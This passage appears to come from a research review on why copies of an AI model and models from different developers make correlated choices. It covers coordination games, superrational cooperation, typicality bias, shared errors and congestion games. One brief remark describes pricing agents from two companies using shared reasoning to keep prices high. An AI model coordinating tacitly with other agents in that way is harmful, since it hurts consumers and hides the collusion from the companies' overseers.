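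An option's position in a list can also make it a focal point, or Schelling point. *GT-HarmBench* (2026) includes a scenario in which two parties must separately choose Alpha or Beta, and lose funding and compatibility if they choose differently. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that "first" or "default" options usually serve as Schelling points. If two companies' agents receive the same options in the same order, that order can help the agents make the same choice without either company intending it.

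### Why copies find it hard to differ

In theory, differing should be the easier task when there are more than two options. Suppose a player picks each of $n$ options with probability $1/n$. Whatever the partner does, the two answers match with probability $1/n$, so the player wins the divergence game with probability

$$1-\frac{1}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}$$

No strategy can guarantee more, because the partner might also be choosing at random, and then every choice has exactly this chance of success. Choosing at random guarantees only $1/n$ when the players have to match.

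If two copies of a model get the same prompt and win by giving different answers, they can win at most $(n-1)/n$ of the time when there are $n$ possible answers, even if they know each other perfectly. This is because they agree least often when all the answers are equally likely, and favouring any answer makes them agree more. A model that gives one answer half the time and scatters the rest over many others will agree with its copy at least 25% of the time, which is close to the average in the experiment. If the model always gives the same answer, the copies never win.

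Two agents that need to make different choices can succeed every time without randomising if they have different favourites. Copies of the same agent have the same favourites, so they have to randomise unless something in their prompts tells them apart.

Ballestero and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify the models' written reasoning and found that, in the divergence treatment, the models usually planned to choose something obscure. The researchers regard this as the correct strategic logic. It is sensible against a stranger, but copies of the same model are likely to find the same things obscure. Across all the models, one in five of the shapes chosen was a pentagon. Reasoning suited to differing was 68 percentage points more common than in the picking treatment, but agreement was only 31 points lower.

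### What the checks rule out

Ballestero and colleagues tested whether the models agreed because they couldn't produce enough different answers. They had 14 of the models list 100 valid answers (or every letter or month) and then choose one from the list at random. Most models had no trouble with the lists. Agreement between copies fell to 12%, from 26% for the same models in the divergence treatment, so the models could have given more varied answers in that treatment than they did.

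The copies were still poor at choosing randomly, since truly random choices from lists of that length would agree only about 2% of the time on average. Giving two copies different procedures worked better than asking both to randomise. When one used the list and the other answered the ordinary divergence prompt, they agreed only 4% of the time, as rarely as people.

The researchers also ran ten models at the lowest and highest temperatures each one allowed. Higher temperatures made copies of a model agree less in all three treatments, which helped when they had to differ and hurt when they had to match. But even with the models at their highest temperature, people were still better at differing and the models were still better at matching.

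Telling the models about their partner made little difference to how often they agreed. When the prompt described the partner as a person using an identical copy of the model, agreement rose by 1.7 percentage points in the coordination treatment and fell by 2 in the divergence treatment. The models discussed randomising more often when they were told the partner was using a copy, but they did not get much better at it. Describing the partner only as another person changed agreement rates by about one percentage point.

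The researchers then gave each run a persona based on the age, sex, job, ethnicity and education of one of the human subjects. This made the models behave more like people, but copies of the same model still agreed significantly more often than people did in the divergence treatment. When different models were paired, personas didn't help them differ and made it harder for them to match.

A difference between the prompts slightly weakens the headline comparison. The coordination and divergence prompts told models to "think thoroughly", but the picking prompt did not. When the researchers added those words to the picking prompt, agreement between copies dropped from 57% to 45% in the 14 models they could still test. The 45% rate is still three times the rate for people. The instruction may explain why three models, including Claude 4 Sonnet, agreed less often when trying to match than when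 just picking. The reward for matching therefore had a larger effect than the main figures suggest, and the reward for differing had a smaller one.

The models all date from 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released much stronger ones. A model that randomises well, perhaps by running code, would do far better in the divergence treatment, but its choices might not change when nobody has told it to differ.

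### Copies playing for payoffs

In the naming experiment, every way of matching was worth the same. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead tested copies of a model in one-round games where some outcomes were better than others. The copies knew they were playing against the same model but couldn't communicate.

The researchers compared the results with a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player can gain by changing strategy alone. In one game, two players want to make the same choice, but one prefers A and the other prefers B. They get 3 and 2 respectively if both choose A, 2 and 3 if both choose B, and nothing if their choices differ. In the equilibrium where both randomise, each chooses their own favourite 60% of the time, so they match only 48% of the time and get an average of 1.2 each. If two copies both choose A without randomising, they get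 3 and 2, so even the player who prefers B does better than in that equilibrium.

Each score compares the players' joint payoff $a$ with the payoff $N$ of the worst equilibrium in which both play the same way. If $O$ is the best possible joint payoff and $W$ the worst, the score is

$$\frac{a-N}{O-N}\ \text{ if } a \ge N, \qquad \frac{a-N}{N-W}\ \text{ if } a < N$$

A score of 0 therefore means the outcome matches the equilibrium, 1 is the best possible outcome and −1 is the worst. Because the benchmark is the worst such equilibrium, a positive score is not a very demanding standard.

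Sinishaw and colleagues tested 13 models on seven types of two-player game with two to ten actions. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, beat the benchmark in nearly all the game types, and Gemini got the best possible outcome in five. The other 11 were small models that anyone can download, and their results depended heavily on the game. Many did well where both players gain from making the same choice. Several scored below −0.5 where the players needed to choose different actions, which means that copies of the same model often chose the same action. Larger models in this group did not reliably do better than smaller ones.

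Sinishaw and colleagues attribute these failures to the lack of a tie-breaker, such as a player number. But GPT-5.6 Luna scored at least 0.86 in the same type of game, which copies with identical prompts could not do. With two actions and equal payoffs, identical copies choose differently at most half the time. This is also the equilibrium rate, so they can't score above zero except by luck. The copies' prompts must therefore have differed. The researchers describe querying them as Player 1 and Player 2, and a rule such as "Player 1 takes the first action" would be enough to coordinate them. If that is what happened, the stronger models used a difference in roles that the weaker ones did not.

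The copies did worse in games between two teams of two or three agents each. When each agent could choose from three actions, most models scored below the equilibrium in nearly every type of game. The researchers left the two commercial models out of the team games because of the cost, so these results are weak evidence about the best current models. They also ran no comparison in which the agents did not know they were facing copies, so the good scores may come from shared habits rather than from reasoning about a copy.

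### "A copy of me will choose what I choose"

Reasoning about a copy matters most in the Prisoner's Dilemma, where two players each choose to cooperate or defect. In one version, they get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting earns one point more whatever the other player does, so it is the standard game-theoretic choice. But if both players defect, each gets 1 point instead of the 2 they would have got by both cooperating.

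A player facing an exact copy might instead reason that the copy will make the same choice, so the only possible outcomes are 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 point each if both defect, which makes cooperating better. The writer Douglas Hofstadter called this reasoning superrationality. Philosophers disagree about whether it is sound. It is sound under evidential decision theory, because a player's choice is evidence of what the copy will do, but not under causal decision theory, because the choice does not cause the copy's choice.

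Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, tested how agents respond to partners that are only partly similar. They told nine models that the other agent's decision-making was some percentage similar to their own, from 0% to 100%, and that the other agent had the same information. Many of the models treated this percentage as the probability $s$ that the other agent would make the same choice, and assumed that it would otherwise defect. Cooperating then earns $2s$ on average and defecting earns 1, so cooperating is better if

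$$2s > 1, \quad \text{that is,} \quad s > 0.5$$

When the prompt did not mention similarity, every model except the old GPT-4o defected essentially every time. When the prompt included a similarity score, six of the nine models always defected at 0%, reached full cooperation between 60% and 80%, and always cooperated at 100%. Raising the payoff for mutual cooperation to 5 lowered the formula's threshold to 20%, and the models that responded to similarity also began cooperating at lower scores.

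Similarity doesn't lead every model to cooperate. Of the other three, GPT-5.4 mini always defected, GPT-4o chose more or less at random, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated 70% of the time at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Haiku's reasoning in one answer at 100% was that defecting was the better choice for both players, so two identical players would both defect.

That answer also relies on the copy choosing the same thing. So for most models, the signal changed what the agents agreed on rather than how often they agreed. Two copies would both defect without the signal and both cooperate when the score was high enough. This may be why telling models about a copy had so little effect in the naming experiment, where knowing that a copy will give the same answer doesn't help a model decide which city to name.

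This kind of reasoning can backfire when the players need to choose differently. In the game of Chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and the worst outcome is for neither to swerve. Gemma 4 always went straight when told that the other driver was 0% similar, apparently reasoning that a completely different driver would swerve. Two such agents would crash, because both drivers see the same score.

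The models were also bad at judging whether a similarity score meant anything. In some runs, Kundu and colleagues told them that the score came from comparing random coin tosses or die rolls. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 still cooperated when the score was high. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 mostly recognised the score as noise, but even they sometimes cooperated when it reached 100%. The models' choices also changed when the researchers described the same scores as percentages of difference instead of similarity. Claude then defected throughout, and Gemma cooperated only at 0% difference.

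These results are based on ten answers per setting, mostly from cheaper models with little time to reason. More capable models may be more inclined to cooperate with copies of themselves. Kundu and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 evaluations of Claude Opus 4.7, which found that more capable models tended to favour evidential decision theory more. Such cooperation benefits the agents, but not always everyone else, since two companies' pricing agents could use the same reasoning to keep prices high.

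### Strategies for hundreds of agents

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) asked three models to write strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict. Unlike a one-word answer such as the name of a city, a strategy has to cover many situations. Each model described its strategies in words and then turned them into programs. Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for a collective one, using several synonyms for each. The models wrote 512 strategies for each combination of model, attitude and game, or 9,216 in all.

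Willis and colleagues measured how alike the strategies were by running each program through every possible sequence of other players' moves in a short four-player game. On their scale, a set of random response patterns would have a diversity of 1. In a public goods game, each model's selfish strategies scored between 0.6 and 0.8, and its collective strategies scored 1.3. The selfish strategies were alike largely because they hardly ever contributed, while the collective ones differed in how many other players had to contribute before they would. Copies of one model can therefore share a general aim and still write noticeably different strategies. The study had no human-written strategies for comparison, so it is unclear whether these sets are unusually uniform.

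Similar strategies did the most visible harm in a game that rewards a division of labour. The group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute, and any further contributions are wasted. Groups of collective agents contributed too much. A large group gets about 75% of the way from the worst possible total payoff to the best if everyone contributes, and about 25% of the way if nobody does. To do better, some agents need to contribute while others don't, and an instruction to be altruistic gives them no way to decide who should.

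Willis and colleagues also simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and attitude of more successful users. When agents played in groups of 64, selfish strategies took over in all three games, and payoffs ended up 4%, 23% and 15% of the way from the worst to the best. In groups of four, they ended up between 57% and 91% of the way. The agents in this part of the study were not isolated, because the programs had access to how many others had cooperated in the previous round and the users influenced one another. But it does show that a population can end up with uniform strategies even when the original set was varied.

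### From cities and colours to real strategies

Trivial questions, such as naming a colour, are useful in experiments because no answer is better than another, so agents can't agree by all finding the right one. A company's agent rarely faces such questions. Its options usually differ in value, so some agreement is reasonable even among agents that would rather choose differently from each other.

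Suppose two companies each choose between a market worth 6 and a market worth 4, and split the market if they choose the same one. They would do best to take one each. If they can't communicate and nothing distinguishes them, the equilibrium is for each to choose the larger market 80% of the time. They then agree 68% of the time and earn 3.6 each on average. If both always choose the larger market, they earn only 3 each. So to show that agents are choosing badly, researchers need to compare their agreement rate with the equilibrium rate, not just show that it is high.

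People also coordinate on a focal point much less reliably when they prefer different outcomes, and even very small differences in payoff can cause this. The high matching rates for cities and flowers may therefore overstate how well agents would coordinate when their owners' interests conflict. Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna still beat the equilibrium in games where players preferred different outcomes, though GPT-5.6 Luna's lead was smaller than in pure matching games.

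Two companies' agents will also have different prompts, with different instructions, documents and histories, while copies in the naming experiment got exactly the same words. Such differences could disrupt agreement, as giving copies different procedures did, but only if they affect the choice. Personas changed the answers only partly, and when Romasanta and colleagues varied the company that ChatGPT-5 was advising, its strategic advice changed little.

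Their study is the best evidence that models agree when giving business advice as well as when answering trivial questions, since most of the models they tested favoured the same fashionable options. However, none of its treatments rewards models for choosing differently, which many real strategies require. Choosing differently would also be harder in its either-or format than in the naming experiment. Two copies choosing at random from 100 cities would almost never pick the same one, but two copies choosing at random between low cost and a distinctive product would match half the time. A company that wants its agent to avoid the crowd may need to give it information that rivals' agents lack, because agents told to be different may all make the same unusual choice.

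## How shared training makes models alike

Models from different companies share no weights and exchange no messages, but when Ballestero and colleagues asked for any city, colour or flower, pairs of different models agreed 36% of the time, compared with 14% for people. The models' developers train on much of the same public text, use similar network designs and reward answers that people rate highly. Some also train on other models' outputs, and most use sampling methods that favour likely words. Any of these practices could make models alike, but the evidence is much better for some than for others.

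### Pretraining text and architecture

A base model, which has been through pretraining only, imitates the text it was trained on. If two developers train on mostly the same web pages, their base models should learn the same common phrases and stock examples. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) suggests that this overlap may be one reason why models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google make similar forecasting errors, along with post-training on human feedback and the transformer, the network design that all three use. These explanations are conjectures, and they are hard to test because companies rarely publish their training data and nearly all models use the transformer and text from the public web, which leaves few differing models to compare. A direct test of the effect of training data would be to train otherwise identical models on separate collections of text.

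The correlations that the paper tries to explain, 0.74 to 0.82 over 568 yes-or-no questions, are also hard to interpret. An error here is the forecast minus the outcome, so both models' errors on a question include the same outcome. Suppose half the questions turn out yes, and two forecasters who know nothing guess independently around 50%, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Their errors would still have a correlation of 0.86.

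A small experiment in *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) suggests that pretraining supplies a model's favourite answers and that a later stage of training makes the model stick to them. When asked to name one US state at a time, models repeatedly gave states like California and Texas. When asked for states with probabilities, Claude 4 Sonnet gave figures close to how often each state appears in RedPajama, a public collection of pretraining text. The model had apparently retained the variety of the text, although its ordinary answers showed little of it.

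### Typicality bias

Researchers can study post-training more directly by comparing a model before and after each step. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reviews several such comparisons. In one, models trained on human feedback gave less varied output than models trained by supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate example answers. Another traced the loss of variety to preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that raters prefer. After this step, repeated answers to the same question all had the same meaning for 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness. This isn't necessarily bad on a factual test, because the repeated answer may be correct.

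The evidence on supervised fine-tuning is mixed. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites work in which every stage of post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, reduced diversity. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that it could make output too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. But both reviews report that preference optimisation makes output more uniform.

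Zhang and colleagues trace this to the raters. Psychologists have long known that people tend to like text that is familiar and easy to process. If raters favour such text even when it is no better, the training rewards it. Zhang and colleagues call this typicality bias. In their model, the reward $R$ for an answer $y$ to a given prompt is

$$R(y) = u(y) + \alpha \log p_0(y) + \text{noise}$$

Here $u(y)$ is the answer's actual quality, and $p_0(y)$ is the probability that the base model gives it, a proxy for familiarity. The bias exists if $\alpha$ is above zero. The researchers tested this on 6,874 pairs of answers from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. The answers in each pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating, but raters still tended to find the more probable one more helpful. The estimate of $\alpha$ was 0.57 with one base model as the reference and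 0.65 with another.

Preference training usually maximises the reward minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for moving away from the base model. The best solution is a model that gives each answer $y$ with a probability proportional to

$$p_0(y)^{\gamma}\, e^{u(y)/\beta}$$

where $\gamma$ equals $1 + \alpha/\beta$ and is therefore above 1 whenever the bias exists.

When several answers are equally good, the exponential term is the same for all of them and cancels, leaving only the base model's probabilities raised to the power $\gamma$. Suppose there are three equally good answers, with $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.2$, so that $\gamma = 4$.

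| Answer | Base model | After preference training |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 87% |
| B | 30% | 11% |
| C | 20% | 2% |

Two copies of the base model would agree 38% of the time, and two copies of the trained model 76% of the time. Training has the same effect as cutting the temperature to a quarter, except that the change applies to whole answers and the developer has built it into the model.

This explains why one model repeats itself, but only partly explains why different companies' models agree. Suppose a second company's base model also prefers A, with probabilities of 40%, 35% and 25%. The same training raises agreement between the two companies' models from 36% to 54%. But if the second base model prefers B, with 30%, 50% and 20%, agreement falls from 34% to 19%. In this calculation, typicality bias makes models more alike only if they already have the same favourites, which overlapping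 pretraining text could give them. Raters may add to the effect, since those at different companies probably find much the same things familiar.

The evidence that the bias exists is stronger than the evidence for its size. Zhang and colleagues measured familiarity per word fragment, but the formula uses the probability of the whole answer, so 0.57 can't be inserted into it directly. A predictable answer may also be more helpful because it is clearer, and equal ratings for correctness would not rule that out. If the bias is real, collecting more ratings or predicting them better won't remove it, because the model would be learning what raters actually prefer.

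Chen and colleagues studied single models before teams, and report that more strongly aligned models produced a narrower range of research ideas without much gain in quality. This fits the theory, but models differ in more than their post-training, so it is weaker evidence than a comparison of one model before and after post-training.

### Other models' outputs, and sampling

Developers sometimes train a model on text that another model wrote, which could pass on the other model's habits. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) mentions this as a possible reason why different companies' models write alike, but leaves the cause open because the companies keep their training details private.

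Kim, Garg and colleagues found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong. They knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Training on similar web pages is unlikely to produce such a close match, but a common base model could explain it as easily as training one model on the other's outputs could.

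Researchers have traced a model's habit to its source when the training data was public. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes how Hamilton and Mimno traced a stock pattern in AI-written stories, involving the name Elias and a lighthouse, to 3,053 stories in an open model's post-training data. Another model trained on the same stories might well develop the same habit.

Sampling is the last stage at which models can become more alike. With a common setting called top-p, the software draws only from the most likely words that together make up, say, 90% of the probability. This removes unusual words, but it can't be the main cause of the similarity. Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, found that models were still becoming more alike with the restriction turned off. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting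 Shared Error Across Models*, avoided sampling by reading the probability that each model gave to "yes" when judging whether a claim was true. The errors of different models had an average correlation of 0.25. They also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to judge the same claims, and the probes' errors had a correlation of 0.28. The models therefore seem to be alike before they produce any text, although training the probes on labelled claims may have added some similarity.

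### When two models make the same mistake

Since accurate models agree whenever both are right, researchers need to know how much agreement accuracy alone would produce. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, calculate this for multiple-choice questions. Suppose two models are right with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, independently of each other, and otherwise choose at random among the wrong options. With $k$ options, they agree with probability

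$$A_{\text{exp}} = p_1 p_2 + \frac{(1-p_1)(1-p_2)}{k-1}$$

If two models are each right 80% of the time on four-option questions, the agreement expected by chance is $0.64 + 0.04/3$, or about 65%. If they agree 75% of the time, they exceed chance by about 10 points out of a possible 35, which gives a similarity score of 0.28. Goel and colleagues' measure works this way but uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so it also depends on how confident the models are.

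Kim and colleagues used a simpler method and counted only the questions that both models got wrong. Their two main datasets came from public leaderboards.

| | HuggingFace | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Same answer when both are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Expected from random wrong answers | 13% | 33% |
| Effect of the same developer | +6.6 points | +2.2 points |
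| Effect of the same architecture | +7.6 points | not available |
| Effect if both models are more accurate | +5.0 points | +13.5 points |

The last three rows come from a regression that estimates each effect with the others held fixed. "More accurate" means one standard deviation above the average model. All pairs on HuggingFace and 97.5% of pairs on Helm agreed more often than they would have if their wrong answers were random. The effect of architecture may include the effects of shared data or a shared base model, since models with the same architecture can have these in common too.

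In a third dataset, 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions. Any two models' errors were also highly correlated, typically at about 0.65. But each error is the model's rating minus a person's, so any oddity in the person's rating enters both models' errors and raises the correlation, much as the common outcome does in forecasting.

Random wrong answers are also a low baseline for the leaderboards. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* uses a stricter one. It tested 38 models on ten benchmarks and compared their mistakes with their answers to unrelated open-ended prompts. Models that structured their prose more alike, as measured by how well a file-compression program could shrink two answers together, tended to share more wrong answers, even at the same accuracy. The correlation between difference in structure and shared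 errors was modest, averaging −0.22, but it was negative on all ten benchmarks. Whatever makes models write alike may therefore also lead them to share more mistakes.

Question format also affects how easily shared gaps in knowledge can be seen. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) examined 67 models. Almost every multiple-choice science question was answered correctly by at least one model. When the models had to write their own answers to the same questions, there were some that no model got right. With 67 models and a handful of options, a few lucky guesses can hide a gap in knowledge that all the models share.

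Models from different companies have somewhat less in common than models from the same company. In Gorbett and colleagues' study of 15 open models, the errors of one type of probe had an average correlation of 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families. The small gap suggests that each company's own data and methods are not the main cause of the similarity.

### Open-ended writing

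Jiang and colleagues tested whether models also give similar answers when there is no right answer. They gave more than 70 models 100 open-ended requests from real conversations, such as writing a motto for a social media page, and had each model answer every request 50 times. They reported 25 of the models in detail. They measured similarity by comparing the embeddings of the answers. In 79% of cases, one model's answers to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. The average similarity between different models' answers ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" to advertise a phone case.

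These scores look high next to the 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to different requests. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to one request have the same topic and format. They found that answers to the same request with clearly different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief, typically scored 0.70 to 0.72. An average of 0.71 between two models therefore doesn't show that they had the same ideas. Shared topic and format don't explain all of the similarity, though, because Jiang and colleagues' pairs scored above 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

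Counting ideas avoids the problem with similarity scores. Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river. This was one of the least varied of the 12 topics they tried. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so the figure means little without human answers for comparison. The researchers tried to collect some online but suspected that language models had written most of them.

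In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and to seven models from different developers. They measured how far apart the answers were in meaning, where 0 is identical.

| Test | Between models | Between people |
|---|---|---|
| Unusual uses for an object | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Chain of associated words | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Ten unrelated words | 0.665 | 0.819 |

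The models' answers were about as original as people's when scored one at a time, but far more alike as a group. Phrasing explains some of this similarity. When the researchers kept only one-word uses, the distance between answers was 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, which halves the gap. Five models from Meta's Llama family were hardly any closer to one another than the unrelated models were (0.441 against 0.445), so having the same developer made little difference on this test.

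*CreativityNeuro* (2026) tested six models from three families on the third task, which asks for words as unrelated as possible. "Galaxy", "quasar" and "xylophone" were among each family's 30 most common words.

### Do more capable models grow more alike?

Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. Kim and colleagues' regression shows the same pattern, even for models with different developers and architectures. Part of this may come from the baseline, which assumes that models pick wrong answers at random. Strong models mostly fail on hard questions. If these tend to have one especially tempting wrong option, the baseline understates the expected agreement more for strong models than for weak ones.

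Models' mistakes can also become more similar without the models failing together more often. *Three Ceilings* (2026) divides errors into common ones, which all models make, and idiosyncratic ones, particular to each model. It assumes that progress removes the idiosyncratic errors faster. Suppose that all models fail on 5% of questions, and that each also fails independently on 20% of the rest. If both figures later fall to 4%, the models fail together less often, even though common errors make up a larger share of each model's mistakes.

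| | Earlier models | Later models |
|---|---|---|
| One model's error rate | 24% | 7.8% |
| Share of its errors that are common | 21% | 51% |
| Chance that two models both fail | 8.8% | 4.2% |

The later models' errors are much more alike than the earlier models' were, but two later models fail together half as often. The danger is that people may grow confident that a second model will catch the first one's mistakes, even though it now catches a smaller share of them.

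The best evidence that models are becoming more alike in creative work is Patel and colleagues' study of 68 models released between March 2023 and July 2026. They compared only models from different providers released around the same time. On the unusual-uses test, the average distance between models fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On Jiang and colleagues' 100 requests, it fell only from 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that a few companies with many models weren't driving the result, they repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per family in each period, and the trend was downward every time.

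Release date is only a rough stand-in for capability, and the study can't separate the effect of capability from the effects of changes in data or training methods. Answer length may also matter. When Wenger and Kenett used a prompt that produced longer answers, the distance between models fell from 0.459 to 0.427, so newer models could look more alike just because they write more.

The newer models that Schaeffer and colleagues studied don't show a clear trend. A model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity of 0.805, close to what Jiang and colleagues had reported. The newer models used the river metaphor slightly less than 43 of the older ones, which used it in 90.2% of answers, though the prompts differed by a word. There is therefore fairly good evidence that models' mistakes are becoming more alike, but the evidence for their writing comes mainly from one of two tests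 in a single study.

### Are models converging on the truth?

A less worrying explanation is that models grow alike because they are getting closer to the truth. Models can make many different mistakes about a chemical reaction, but there is usually only one right answer, so models that learn chemistry well will agree on it, whatever data they learned from. Wenger and Kenett cite a related proposal by Huh and colleagues, who measured the similarity of models' internal representations and suggested that large models will inevitably become more alike.

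Models that are usually right will often agree, even if they are unrelated. By Goel and colleagues' formula, two unrelated models that are each right half the time on four-option questions agree on a third of them, and two that are right 90% of the time agree on 81%. Accuracy may also explain some agreement on answers marked wrong. If the answer key is wrong, good models will give the same correct answer and be marked wrong for it. Kim and colleagues add that some wrong answers are closer to correct than others, and that more accurate models may choose those more often.

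Such cases would have to be very common to explain all the shared errors. Over 80% of the HuggingFace questions had ten options, yet when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 42% of the time. The truth also can't explain why models favour "xylophone" in a list of unrelated words, since thousands of other words would fit equally well.

An accurate picture of how people write would include how much they vary, so converging on one would not by itself make the models' answers alike. In the tests that included people, the models varied much less than the people did, and the US states experiment suggests that a model can learn how varied the text is and still give the same few answers.

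## Shared information and public feedback as a third cause

A forecast, price or traffic report that reaches many agents can make them act alike even if they exchange no messages. When this information describes the agents' own past choices, their current choices affect what all of them see next, so this public feedback is partly a form of social influence.

Acting alike does the most harm when a choice gets worse as more agents make it, as with roads, markets and computing capacity. Economists and physicists have studied this problem since the 1990s, using a bar in New Mexico as the standard example.

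### The El Farol problem

In *Inductive Reasoning and Bounded Rationality*, Arthur (1994) imagined 100 people who each decide every week whether to go to El Farol, a bar in Santa Fe. The evening is enjoyable if fewer than 60 people come. They cannot consult one another and know only how many people came in past weeks.

When everyone believes the same forecast, their response makes it wrong. If all 100 people expect a quiet night at the bar, they all go and it is packed, while a shared expectation of a crowd leaves it empty.

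Arthur simulated people who used different forecasting rules, such as "the same as last week", "the average of the last four weeks" or "the same as two weeks ago". Each person had several rules and followed whichever had been most accurate so far. Attendance kept fluctuating, but its average settled at 60. At any time, about 40% of the rules in use predicted more than 60 people and the rest predicted fewer, though the rules in each group kept changing.

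Arthur left readers to consider what would happen if everyone had the same set of rules. They would all see the same record, find the same rule most accurate and make the same forecast, so attendance would be either 0 or 100 every week.

### The minority game

Three years later, Challet and Zhang simplified the problem in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*. In their minority game, an odd number of players repeatedly choose side A or side B, and those on the less crowded side win. Players see only a record of which side won in each of the last few rounds. A strategy is a table that gives a choice for every possible record. With a memory of three rounds, there are $2^3 = 8$ possible records and therefore $2^8 = 256$ strategies. Each player holds a few strategies drawn at random and uses the one that would have done best so far.

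With 1,001 players, at most 500 can win a round. If 1,000 of them choose the same side, only one player wins and 499 possible wins are wasted. Challet and Zhang therefore measured waste by how far attendance fluctuated around the halfway point.

In one experiment, the worst player was repeatedly replaced with a copy of the best. When a copy sometimes received one new strategy, the swings shrank over time. When every copy was exact, all the players eventually became clones of one successful player. The result was "tremendous waste", because that player's strategy had been good only when the others used different ones.

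Shared information can also help. Cavagna's *Irrelevance of memory in the minority game* replaced the record of past winners with random bits. When all the players saw the same invented record, the game went much as before, and for some memory lengths the players wasted less than if they had chosen at random. When each player saw a different invented record, they did no better than chance. *Relevance of memory in Minority Games* later showed that real and invented records give similar but not identical results. A common signal, even a meaningless one, can help players with varied strategies because they can respond to it in opposite ways, which clones with one strategy can't do.

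### AI agents at the bar

Takata, Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, placed 20 AI agents around a simulated bar and found that they only partly solved the problem, behaving more like people than like ideal players. The agents could talk to one another, so the study does not isolate the effect of shared information.

*Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (Mori and Johnson, 2026) studied groups of three or four agents that did not communicate. In the main comparison, four agents each decided every round whether to request a resource that could serve two, after seeing how many had requested it in recent rounds. An agent won a point if it requested the resource and at most two agents did so, or if it held back and more than two requested. Otherwise it lost a point. The system was overloaded, with three or four requests, in 72.5% of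 rounds with larger models and 53.8% with smaller ones. If each agent had decided by tossing a coin, the system would have been overloaded in $5/16$ of rounds, or about 31%.

Mori and Johnson suggest that similar reasoning leads agents to make requests at the same time, especially when the models are more capable. This correlation can cause overload because it multiplies the variance of total demand by $1+(N-1)r$, the same factor that lowers the effective number of agents. Demand therefore exceeds capacity by a wide margin more often.

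But high overload can also come from agents that request too often. Four independent agents that each request 75% of the time would overload the system in 74% of rounds, slightly more often than the larger models did. The coin-toss benchmark is also strict for agents playing for points. If all four request with the same probability and none can gain by changing it, that probability is about 65%, which causes overload in 57% of rounds. The smaller models overloaded the system slightly less often than that.

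Another result points to excessive demand. In groups of three agents with a capacity of one, overload ranged from 25% with prompts that made all the agents cautious to 89% with prompts that made them all optimistic. Yet the optimistic agents scored about 2.98 on Mori and Johnson's index, on which three uncorrelated agents score 3. They had converged on requesting nearly all the time, which correlation does not detect.

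The comparison of larger and smaller models is weak too, because the 43 runs also differed in personality prompts and in how the researchers added randomness, and some of the models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 Turbo, were old. The study shows that these agents shared the resource badly, but not that intelligence caused this.

### Two roads and one warning

Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, varied the shared information directly. Fifty agents, all copies of GPT-5.4 mini, commuted every morning on one of two identical roads. If $n$ of the $N$ drivers take a road, the trip takes

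$$t(n) = 20 + 80\,\frac{n}{N}$$

minutes. If a share $p$ of drivers takes one road and $1-p$ takes the other, the average over all drivers is

$$p\,(20+80p) + (1-p)\,(20+80(1-p)) = 60 + 160\left(p-\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

The average is 60 minutes if the drivers split evenly and 100 if they all take the same road. If each driver tossed a coin, it would be 60.8.

Every agent saw its own road choices and travel times from the past five days and was prompted to consider how other drivers might react. The study compared four morning broadcasts, with ten 60-day runs for each.

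| Morning broadcast | Average trip | Share choosing the road that was emptier yesterday |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96 min | 96% |
| Yesterday's travel time on both roads | 71 min | 69% |
| A tip naming yesterday's emptier road | 64 min | 54% |
| The tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it | 95 min | 4% |

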